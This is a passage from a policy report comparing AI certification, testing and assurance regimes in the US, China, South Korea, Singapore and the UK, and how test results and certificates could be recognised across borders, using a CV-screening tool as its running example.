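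Colorado's affirmative defence dealt with this objection fairly well, because a company had to find and cure the violation as well as follow a framework. The state's presumption was more vulnerable to it, since a hospital could complete every assessment and still miss the career-break problem. A better defence would require companies to show test results for the harm in question.

The closest precedents are state cybersecurity laws. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO/IEC 27000 series. Utah, Connecticut and Iowa have passed similar laws, though Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages. Florida's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024, arguing that it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

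There is little evidence that these laws reduce breaches. No published study appears to have isolated their effect, which is hard to do because large companies use the same security systems in many states. Court records add little because most breach cases settle, and a defence may affect the settlement without a judge ruling on it. Researchers might learn more from a 2025 Texas law that protects only businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages. They could compare breaches at companies just below and just above that limit.

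The evidence on disclosure, the approach Colorado has now chosen, is better. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2011) found that state laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. But an applicant who learns that a tool helped reject them can do less than someone who learns of a breach and can watch their bank accounts. The benefit of Colorado's notices will therefore depend heavily on whether the human review is genuine.

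### Federal purchasing

A buying condition applies before a sale and doesn't depend on anyone suing. It also gives the federal government influence over AI products without a new law. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued rules on how agencies buy and use AI. The rules require agencies to take extra precautions with high-impact AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's access to employment.

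An agency that relied heavily on the CV tool would therefore have to test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it and give applicants a way to appeal. Because the agency would need information from the provider to do this, it could make test results a condition of the contract. The rules don't require an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or set a maximum gap between groups, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive these precautions in some cases.

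The security requirements are stricter. An online CV tool would generally need authorisation under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks cloud services against controls from NIST's SP 800-53. A provider without authorisation could lose the sale even if its tool was more accurate than its competitors'.

In December 2025, the budget office added contract requirements that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Ideological neutrality is much harder to check than a security control because there is no ISO or IEC standard for measuring it. Two agencies could test the same model with different questions and reach opposite conclusions.

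Federal purchasing rules don't bind private employers, but these employers could still benefit if a provider uses the same tests for all its customers. A provider that sells only to private hospitals could ignore the rules.

### Recognised standards for medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. Most went through a process in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA keeps a database of standards it recognises, including ISO 14971 on risk management and IEC 62304 on the software life cycle.

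A company applying to sell software that detects melanoma can declare that it followed IEC 62304, and the FDA can accept that declaration in place of some of the detailed evidence on software development. The company still has to show that the software detects melanoma well enough for its intended use. It may use another method instead of a recognised standard, but it then has to provide more explanation and evidence.

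Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules for medical device manufacturers have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard on quality management for those devices. This makes ISO 13485 compulsory, but declaring conformity to ISO 14971 is voluntary.

A manufacturer can also submit a plan to the FDA that describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for the melanoma software might allow retraining on new images as long as the software still detects at least 90% of melanomas on a fixed test set.

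Under this system, standards shorten the review but do not replace it, because FDA staff can still question a declaration or ask for more data. A similar system for hiring tools would need an agency with the authority and staff to review them, and product standards that specify what a good hiring tool must achieve.

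## Launch filings, certificates and voluntary testing in Asia and the United Kingdom

China requires the providers of many chatbots and other generative AI services to complete a government filing before launch. The standard behind the filing sets numeric pass marks, which EU and US rules mostly lack. South Korea has a general AI law but leaves certification voluntary. Singapore publishes voluntary test methods, and the United Kingdom has focused first on the skills of the people who check AI systems.

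### Filing a service in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. A general chatbot would normally need a filing. The CV tool probably wouldn't, because the provider sells it to employers, but a careers chatbot open to any job seeker might.

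The provider applies through its local cyberspace office, and the national regulator completes the filing. If an application only calls a model that already has a filing, its provider registers it with the local office instead. Once the service is live, the provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on recent filings. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Registrations more than doubled in ten months while filings grew by two-thirds, which suggests more companies are building on models that already have a filing. The totals leave out failed and abandoned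 submissions, so they don't show how hard it is to pass.

A provider that skips the filing process risks an order to suspend its service. The filing therefore has far more force than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which is voluntary.

### The Chinese pass marks

The standard for the assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. The October 2023 draft of TC260-003 already had the standard's 5% limit on illegal content in a data source and its list of 31 risks, as Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reported.

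The "T" in "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. But it is meant to support filing and registration, so a provider that ignored it would have to persuade the regulator in some other way.

| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data of each type, such as text or images, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
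| The same data, with software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 with software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Only two of these pass marks, the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% mark for answers, are "shall" requirements in the main text. The others are in an appendix of reference methods. The mark is lower for manual checks than for software checks, presumably because people notice problems that a keyword filter misses.

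The sample sizes are reasonable. A result of 96% on 4,000 sampled items has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, however large the full dataset is. A result of 90% on 1,000 answers has a margin of about 1.9 points. A model whose true rate is 88% would therefore rarely reach 90% by luck, as long as the questions are a fair sample and the testers mark them consistently.

The two refusal tests work well together because a model that refused every question would pass the first but fail the second.

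Providers can use the standard to assess themselves, and regulators and third-party evaluators can use it as a reference. It requires a new in-house assessment after an important update. As with ISO/IEC 42001, the effect of this requirement depends largely on who decides which updates are important.

### What a pass in China means

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks, which fall into five groups:

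| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By gender, age, health or region |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breaches of privacy |
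| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content |

The test therefore measures political conformity as well as safety. An accurate answer about a government failure could count as harming the national image, since the standard doesn't limit that risk to false statements. A general chatbot also can't avoid politics by refusing to answer, because the subjects it should answer questions about include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A specialised model may leave out subjects outside its field, but must then refuse questions about them.

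The percentages are less precise than they look because testers have to judge what harms the national image. The standard calls for written procedures and criteria for recognising each risk, but two testers with different criteria could still give the same answers very different scores.

A single score also doesn't show where a model fails. The question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each risk in the first two groups. If 50 of the 2,000 concern gender discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25. A model that failed all 25 and nothing else would score 97.5%. A pass mark for each group of risks would fix this without much extra testing.

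The discrimination questions test whether a model produces discriminatory content. Even a perfect score would therefore show little about a hiring tool, which can write politely about every applicant and still recommend fewer women.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in a note on its English translation of the standard that it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures, given how quickly Chinese AI companies release new models. The filings show that the process operates on a large scale, but not how closely anyone checks the 4,000 items of training data.

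The standard is more open than its European counterparts about who drafted it. Its preface names about 40 organisations, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so readers can see that companies helped write the test their own models have to pass. The EU's committee, by contrast, keeps its experts' employers confidential.

### South Korea's voluntary certificates

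South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main duties concern generative AI, very powerful systems and "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that make or shape hiring decisions. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system that is both very powerful and high-impact must follow both sets of rules.

Under Article 30, in the English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, the government helps private organisations that test and certify AI. A company with a high-impact system, such as the CV tool's provider, should try to have the system checked in advance, but it can sell the system without a certificate. Public bodies must give priority to certified products when they buy high-impact AI.

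That purchasing rule may be the article's strongest incentive to get certified. If two CV tools suit a public hospital equally well and only one has a certificate, the certificate could decide the sale. A provider that sells only to private employers has less reason to get one.

The Ministry of Science and ICT also plans to offer consulting and financial support for certification and impact assessments to encourage companies to take part voluntarily, according to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*. This would help small providers most. But a subsidy won't help buyers much unless the certificate covers something they care about, and the Act sets no accuracy level or maximum gap between groups.

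Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at only 30 million won, about $21,000. Companies can be fined for not telling users about AI, not appointing a required domestic representative, refusing an inspection or disobeying a corrective order, but not for lacking a certificate. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, which could cost the company far more than the fine.

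Even these penalties are mostly on hold for now. In January 2026, officials announced a grace period of at least a year without investigations or sanctions, and said they might extend it depending on international standards and the market (Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The US International Trade Administration reports an exception for serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. A tool that rejected hundreds of carers might count as a human rights violation, but failing to notify applicants almost certainly wouldn't.

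IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government made the law ineffective by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. The delay is hard to dispute, but the government says companies need time to work out whether the law covers them. It has set up a help desk and published guidelines on high-impact AI and impact assessments. Companies' need for time is a good reason for a short delay, but the criticism will be much harder to answer if the government extends the grace period well beyond January 2027.

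### Singapore's tests without a universal pass mark

Singapore relies on guidance and free software. AI Verify, its testing framework, is a checklist of processes organised around 11 principles of AI governance. It recommends that organisations test regularly for safety and possible harms. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, develops the tools.

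IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) provides the detailed guidance for products built on language models. It covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Testers first choose the relevant risks and set thresholds. They then test the whole application and, if the results are poor, examine its parts, such as input filters.

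The kit has a useful method for the written summaries that make the newer CV tool hard to test. Testers split a summary into short claims and check each one. Suppose the tool's summary of a nurse's CV contains ten claims, nine of them accurate, and a good summary would contain 12. Then:

- precision = accurate claims / claims in the tool's summary = 9/10, or 90%
- completeness = accurate claims / claims in the expected summary = 9/12, or 75%

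The tool rarely invents things but leaves out a quarter of what a recruiter should know.

To test for bias, IMDA suggests comparing results across groups and changing one attribute at a time, as in the 400-CV career-break test. It does not recommend any public benchmark, because the definition of fairness and the characteristics that should affect the decision differ for each use.

IMDA also rejects a universal pass mark and leaves each organisation to set its own, but it gives more guidance on this than most standards do. Some failures, such as producing content that promotes terrorism, call for a threshold of zero on the known test cases. For other failures, organisations can compare an application with human performance, similar products, the underlying model or the application's previous version. An employer could require that the CV tool miss qualified applicants no more often than its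 recruiters do.

As under the EU's AI Act, organisations should set the threshold before testing. They may adjust it afterwards with evidence, and may lower it if another safeguard reduces the risk. This flexibility is realistic, but a provider under pressure to launch can usually find a safeguard to justify a lower threshold. Publishing the original and revised thresholds, with the reason for the change, would make this loophole harder to abuse.

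Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses, which would allow 80 unsafe ones. Agencies can change the threshold. A single failure of the most serious kind, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score. China's 90% test has no such exception. The 95% and 90% thresholds aren't comparable because the questions differ.

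### What Singapore learned from its pilot

Much of the kit came from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Singapore launched in February 2025. The pilot matched companies using generative AI with firms that test it. More than 30 companies from a range of industries took part. IMDA then consulted on a draft kit and received comments from more than 60 companies.

The pilot's report, published in May 2025, contains four main lessons. Testers should concentrate on the risks that matter for the particular use. They shouldn't expect suitable test data to exist already. Checking the final output may not be enough to find the cause of a problem. Language models can help grade answers, but only if people check the grading.

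These lessons came from volunteers, who were probably more careful than the average company. The pilot shows that outside testing of real products is feasible, but not that most companies would pay for it. If each product needs its own test data, testing for certification will stay expensive and results will be hard to compare.

Singapore is trying to reduce that problem by developing shared benchmarks on local facts, local law and undesirable content. Its free tool, Moonshot, grades test results from A to E, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*. A buyer can read a grade quickly, but would need to know which tests the provider chose to run to interpret it.

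The pilot's successor, a sandbox, continues to match companies with testers. According to the AI Verify Foundation, a testing firm has to offer AI testing commercially, show technical expertise and know the difference between testing a model and testing an application. These conditions are sensible but much looser than those for the accreditation that certifiers need.

### Why Britain is starting with people

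The United Kingdom has no general AI law either. Its discrimination and data protection laws apply to hiring tools, and its AI cybersecurity code is voluntary. In the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), officials concentrated on the quality of the firms that check AI systems for others. They compared three ways to improve it:

| Option | What it would show | Main objections |
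|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | An auditor has the right skills | Nobody has agreed which skills are needed, and training is limited |
| Certify assurance processes | A firm carries out, say, bias audits by a sound method | Slow, expensive and hard to apply to bespoke services |
| Accredit assurance firms | A firm is competent and impartial | Few suitable standards, and firms offer very different services |

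The government chose the first option. It argued that best practice is still emerging, so certifying a process could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. A skilled auditor can adopt a better method without waiting for a new certificate. The government cited the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for secure IT products that takes six months to a year on average and that many firms avoid because of the cost.

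The roadmap puts certification of AI products outside its scope and describes its plan as a complement to any certification scheme that might emerge. It therefore does not give a full argument against certifying a CV tool. The most likely obstacle to certifying one is that the standards are unfinished.

Unfinished standards also make it harder to certify people, because an examiner has to know what a competent bias audit looks like. For example, the roadmap suggests that a future certification against ISO/IEC 24027 could build trust in audits, but ISO/IEC 24027 is a Technical Report, which can't contain requirements.

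The choice still has some merit, because a professional body could expel auditors like those behind New York's worst bias audits. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, and a well-trained auditor should be able to recognise a bad metric. But qualified auditors can help job applicants only if employers hire them, which the roadmap doesn't require.

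Training also cannot overcome a refusal to share information. Auditors told the government that clients often withhold information the auditors need, and the government promises in its roadmap to identify what information each kind of check requires. The roadmap mentions, as one solution, a secure environment where auditors can examine a system without taking data away. The CV tool's provider could use one to let an auditor test the tool on real applications without releasing applicants' CVs.

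### Progress since the roadmap

The government launched the group responsible for this work in June 2026, nine months after publishing the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the group, whose other members include the national standards body, the national accreditor and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists three products for the group's first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and the map of information needs. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described all three as under way. Certification of auditors would come later.

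The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. The main result so far is the Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports £10.5 million of government funding for it. If that comes out of the £11 million, about £0.5 million remains for other work.

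The centre may eventually do more for buyers than the professional scheme, because it works on the tests themselves. In September it asked companies, researchers and regulators what they can't test, and it will use the answers to decide which problems to tackle first. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, points out that buyers need to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in the results and how far the results apply to their own setting. Certifying an auditor doesn't give buyers this information unless the auditor also reports it.

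The table compares the four approaches as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Legal force | Who tests | Pass mark | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Filing is compulsory for public generative services that can influence opinion; the standard is "recommended" | The provider or an outside evaluator; the regulator decides on the filing | Yes, including 90% for answers | The provider can't lawfully launch a service that needs a filing, and risks suspension if it does |
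| South Korea | Duties for high-impact AI are compulsory; certification is voluntary | The provider, or a certifier it chooses | None in the Act | No fine for lacking a certificate, but possibly lost public sales; other breaches cost up to 30 million won, mostly on hold until at least January 2027 |
| Singapore | Voluntary | The provider, or a testing firm it chooses | Each organisation sets its own; Litmus has a default of 95% | No penalty under the guidance |
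| United Kingdom | Voluntary | The provider, or an assurance firm it chooses | None | No penalty under the roadmap; discrimination law still applies |

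## Recognition of tests and certificates across borders

Suppose the CV tool's provider pays a laboratory in Singapore €30,000 to test it and then starts selling in Spain, South Korea and New York. If each place requires its own test at the same price, the provider will pay €120,000 in total. For the Singapore report to be accepted in all three markets, the authorities and buyers would need to share terms and test methods, trust the laboratory, and require the same result. The last condition is the hardest to meet, and the schemes that work best in other industries mostly don't depend on it.

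### Shared terms and test methods

Terminology determines which products a rule covers. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, warns that countries can create unnecessary trade barriers by regulating the same risk in different words. Europe has adopted ISO/IEC 22989, the international terminology standard for AI, but some definitions still differ. ISO 31000 defines "risk" in relation to an organisation's objectives, while the European draft defines it in relation to harm, so a provider's risk register could be complete under one and have large gaps under the other.

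Test methods are relatively easy to share across borders, because a metric such as recall is calculated the same way in every country. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that the network's members published a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations in February 2026.

Test data are harder to share across borders than test designs. Most South Korean men interrupt their studies or early careers for at least a year and a half of military service. A career-break test built around Spanish carers wouldn't show how a CV-screening tool treats these men. The tool's provider could reuse the test design in South Korea, but it would need local CVs.

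### Where the European and international committees parted

In September 2024, ETUC reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, on risk management and on trustworthiness, because of "the specificities of the European context". The committee's work list from the end of August 2024 shows where it cooperated and where it didn't:

| Route | Examples |
|---|---|
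| Adopt the international text | Terminology, guidance on risk management, data life cycle |
| Develop jointly, with ISO/IEC in the lead | Logging, transparency taxonomy, methods for reducing bias |
| Write a European standard | Risk management, trustworthiness, quality management, requirements for managing bias |

JTC 21 mostly shared the documents that define terms or describe methods, and wrote its own where a provider has to meet the AI Act's requirements. It had good reason to write its own for risk management, because the international guidance, ISO/IEC 23894, lets an organisation start from its own objectives. But a provider that follows that guidance for customers in Singapore now has to do more work for Europe, and other countries have no joint standard on risks to people to adopt. Joint development might have produced one, though it would also have given national bodies worldwide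 a say in how Europe implements its law.

### What world trade rules require

Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, member governments must use relevant international standards "as a basis" for their technical regulations for products. They are exempt where a standard would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of achieving a legitimate objective, such as safety or the prevention of deceptive practices. If a regulation pursues one of the objectives the agreement names and follows an international standard, the WTO presumes that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade.

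In a dispute over sardine labels, the WTO's appeal judges interpreted an "ineffective" standard as one that fails to achieve a regulation's objective, and an "inappropriate" standard as one that isn't specially suited to it. The EU could plausibly argue that ISO/IEC 23894 is inappropriate for the AI Act, since a guidance document can't require a provider to reduce a risk to applicants.

The agreement also requires governments to accept foreign test results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. A government that doubts a laboratory can therefore refuse its report.

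The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers only goods, which is the main difficulty for the CV tool. A camera with built-in AI is clearly a good, but software that employers use through a website looks more like a service, and services fall under a separate agreement with weaker rules on standards. The EU nevertheless notified its draft AI Act to the WTO's committee on technical barriers in November 2021. In March 2022, China objected that the draft's definition of AI was too broad and asked the EU to drop the authorities' access to source code. The EU defended both provisions. Such discussions let governments raise problems before a law is final, but they can't force a change. Formal disputes also put little pressure on governments, because the WTO's appeal body lost its quorum in 2019 and a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing.

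Trade agreements between smaller groups of countries have begun to mention AI. Azevedo counted five with provisions specific to AI by 2024, and singled out the one between the United Kingdom and Singapore, which covers technical standards and joint testing. Most of these provisions encourage cooperation but do not require countries to accept each other's test reports.

### Trust in laboratories and certifiers

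A Spanish hospital can't easily judge a laboratory in Singapore, so it can rely on accreditors that belong to a multilateral arrangement. Teams from other countries' accreditors examine each member accreditor, normally at least every four years. Those that pass agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. Ten countries would need 45 separate agreements to cover every pair, but only ten memberships in a common arrangement.

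The arrangement binds accreditors but not governments, so a regulator can still insist on a local laboratory. It also covers only the work each laboratory is accredited to do, so a laboratory accredited to test steel can't use it to get a bias test recognized abroad. In AI, ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are the most easily recognized across borders, because accreditors in several countries already approve certifiers for that standard, but these certificates don't cover the CV tool itself.

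Governments can sign mutual recognition agreements that bind them to accept each other's test results and certificates. Under most of these agreements, a laboratory in the exporting country tests a product against the importing country's rules. The exporter doesn't need a second laboratory but must still meet a second set of requirements. How well an agreement works depends heavily on the regulators. In the agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since 1998, the sections on telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic interference worked, but those on medical devices and electrical safety never became fully operational.

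The AI Act lets assessment bodies in countries that have a mutual recognition agreement with the EU do the work of notified bodies. This could help a company that sells biometric systems. It would do little for the provider of a CV-screening tool, which carries out its own assessment and can already include a Singapore laboratory's report in its technical file.

Governments find it easier to promise cooperation than to recognise foreign certificates. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of countries' AI policies, covers both under one heading. The indicators include signing a joint statement on AI with another country, which doesn't give providers permission to sell their products there.

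### The same result under different laws

Even if all authorities trusted the laboratory, they could draw different conclusions from its report. In Case B of the bias audit example, the tool had the same recall for both sexes but an impact ratio of 0.67 for women. An employer in New York City could publish that ratio and keep using the tool, while a court in the EU could ask whether an employer there had sufficient justification for the difference.

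Countries also protect different people. US federal law on age discrimination in employment protects only workers aged 40 and over, while EU law covers all ages. A tool that prefers applicants aged 45 to equally qualified applicants aged 25 might therefore comply with US federal law and break Spanish law. Countries differ in what risk they accept, too. China sets a 90% pass mark for answers, which are judged partly on political criteria that a European regulator would have no reason to recognise.

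A laboratory can still make its report useful in all these places by giving the counts for each group instead of a single verdict. Readers can then calculate the ratio or error rate that local law requires.

### What a mapping between frameworks can do

Several public bodies have published mappings, or crosswalks, which list the passages in two frameworks that deal with the same subject. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's regulator IMDA published one between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify. NIST has also worked on mappings with Japan and lists one for ISO/IEC 42001. If the CV tool's provider has recorded its bias tests for AI Verify, it can use the NIST-IMDA mapping to find where the same records belong under NIST's framework.

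Items in two frameworks can cover the same subject but differ in strictness. Suppose a mapping pairs 80 of the 100 items in a foreign framework with something the provider already does. The provider still has to deal with the other 20 and check each of the 80 pairs, because one document may require a test that the other only suggests. Mappings also become outdated. One that NIST published with its framework in January 2023 used the proposed text of the AI Act, which legislators later changed.

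Catalogues of rules also commonly omit court rulings. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves them out because a court that interprets a rule doesn't create the obligation in it. That limit is sensible for a catalogue, but a provider who relied on one could miss *Hill and Stapleton*, which ruled that employers can't justify discrimination by cost alone.

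*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) says that companies lack official crosswalks. This seems overstated, given the mappings NIST and IMDA have published. The more serious problem is that a provider who follows these mappings gets no legal credit for it in the other country.

### Three precedents

Singapore labels the security of connected devices at four levels. It agreed on mutual recognition of labels with Finland in 2021, Germany in 2022 and South Korea in 2024. Singapore counts the Finnish label as its third level, which requires outside testing. It counts the German label, which rests on the manufacturer's own declaration, only as its second. Officials could match the labels because the schemes draw on the same standard, EN 303 645, and differ mainly in how thoroughly devices are checked. CV tools have no common product standard of this kind.

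The Medical Device Single Audit Program is closer to what a hiring tool's provider would need. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept one audit of a manufacturer's quality management system against ISO 13485 and each country's additional rules. The regulators share the evidence but make their own decisions. The US regulator, for example, can use the audit report in place of a routine inspection but still decides separately whether to authorise a device. Canada made the audit compulsory for most classes of device in 2019.

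Under the Common Criteria arrangement, more than 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates for IT products. Until 2014, this recognition covered the first four of seven levels of scrutiny. The members then limited it to the first two, except for products evaluated against a detailed specification the members have developed together. Deeper evaluations rely more on the evaluator's judgement, so it is harder to be sure that two laboratories would reach the same result. Assessing whether a CV-screening tool is fair takes at least as much judgement.

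An AI version of the medical device audit could start with ISO/IEC 42001, add the European requirements from EN 18286 and include a short module for each further country. It would spare the provider several audits of the same records. Each country would still need to make its own decision about the tool.

### Certifying countries instead of products

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose to certify whole jurisdictions. They focus on frontier models but say the approach could apply more broadly, including to algorithmic bias. It would work in stages:

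1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up regulators and help others do the same.
2. A group of states creates an International AI Organization, which sets minimum standards.
3. The organisation certifies each jurisdiction that has adopted the standards in law and can enforce them.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions.
5. They may also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions.

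One version of the standards would require a licence to run a large data centre, or to develop or deploy any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations. The CV tool's provider probably wouldn't need a licence, but the company that makes the tool's language model might.

The main incentive to join is market access. A state that stayed out could lose customers for its AI products and, if members restricted exports, its chip supply. International agreements often fail because nobody wants the burden of punishing a violator. Trager and colleagues would make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a state that didn't enforce them would risk its own access. The organisation could also monitor companies for countries that can't afford a regulator.

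Trager and colleagues model their plan on international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded the aviation body, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the money-laundering recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. These figures suggest that such bodies can last and gain members. They are weaker evidence that the bodies work, because aircraft improved for many other reasons and a country can adopt every recommendation without reducing money laundering. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such reductions are hard to measure.

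*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an earlier proposal for an international AI organisation, expected states to be reluctant to delegate decisions at first. Trager and colleagues address this concern by leaving company inspections to national regulators, which also protects trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further by letting an international agency monitor compliance remotely and, in time, send auditors into data centres.

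Rival powers could also use the organisation to learn one another's methods, since its experts might need to understand the latest models to write good standards. Trager and colleagues suggest confidential briefings, and letting a state recommend a standard without revealing the technical reasons for it, but they admit that such measures won't fully solve the problem. They also concede that if a key market left, the trade restrictions might weaken or the agreement might collapse.

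On trade law, they argue that the restrictions would probably pass the WTO's necessity test if they reduced risk effectively. The result also depends on whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. A ban on unsafe models might pass, but a ban on a chair designed with an uncertified chatbot would be much harder to defend. Customs officers would also struggle to find out which chatbot the maker had used.

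In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest starting the regime with a few major players. That would be faster, and aligned countries would share information more readily, but the full report acknowledges that a small group would have less legitimacy in countries outside it. No government has yet adopted the plan.

### Certification as the common layer

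Faveri and colleagues want to connect national systems without making them identical. Countries would share a narrow set of standards and add their own priorities. The proposal would combine a certificate for the provider's management system with a certificate for the product, extend the accreditors' arrangement to AI, and ask governments and other large buyers to favour certified AI systems.

| | Trager and colleagues | Faveri and colleagues |
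|---|---|---|
| What gets a certificate | A country's regulatory system | A provider's management system and its product |
| Who issues it | A new international organisation | Accredited certification bodies |
| Cost of having none | Loss of trade with certified countries | A disadvantage with buyers and regulators |
| What countries must agree on | Minimum rules and trade restrictions | A common core of standards and trust in certifiers |

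The proposal from Faveri and colleagues is easier to start, because most of the institutions already exist and no country has to ban anything. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and one of the four authors works for Armilla AI, which sells AI insurance, so readers might expect the proposal to favor certification. Its weak point is the product certificate. Faveri and colleagues say certification shows that a system has met "agreed thresholds of safety, fairness, accountability", but countries haven't agreed on such thresholds for hiring tools.

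They cite NanoDefine, a European project that gave laboratories validated methods and software for deciding whether a substance is a nanomaterial. The EU's definition depends mainly on particle size, so better measurement could settle most disputes, whereas measuring the CV tool's impact ratio more accurately wouldn't determine whether a ratio of 0.67 is lawful.

Even under jurisdictional certification, Spain could accept that Singapore regulates AI competently and still apply its own discrimination law to a tool from Singapore. For hiring tools, it is more practical for countries to recognise the same test evidence and each decide whether the tool is acceptable. Public hospitals in several countries could begin without a treaty by agreeing on one test protocol and accepting results from any accredited laboratory that runs it on local CVs and reports the counts for each group.
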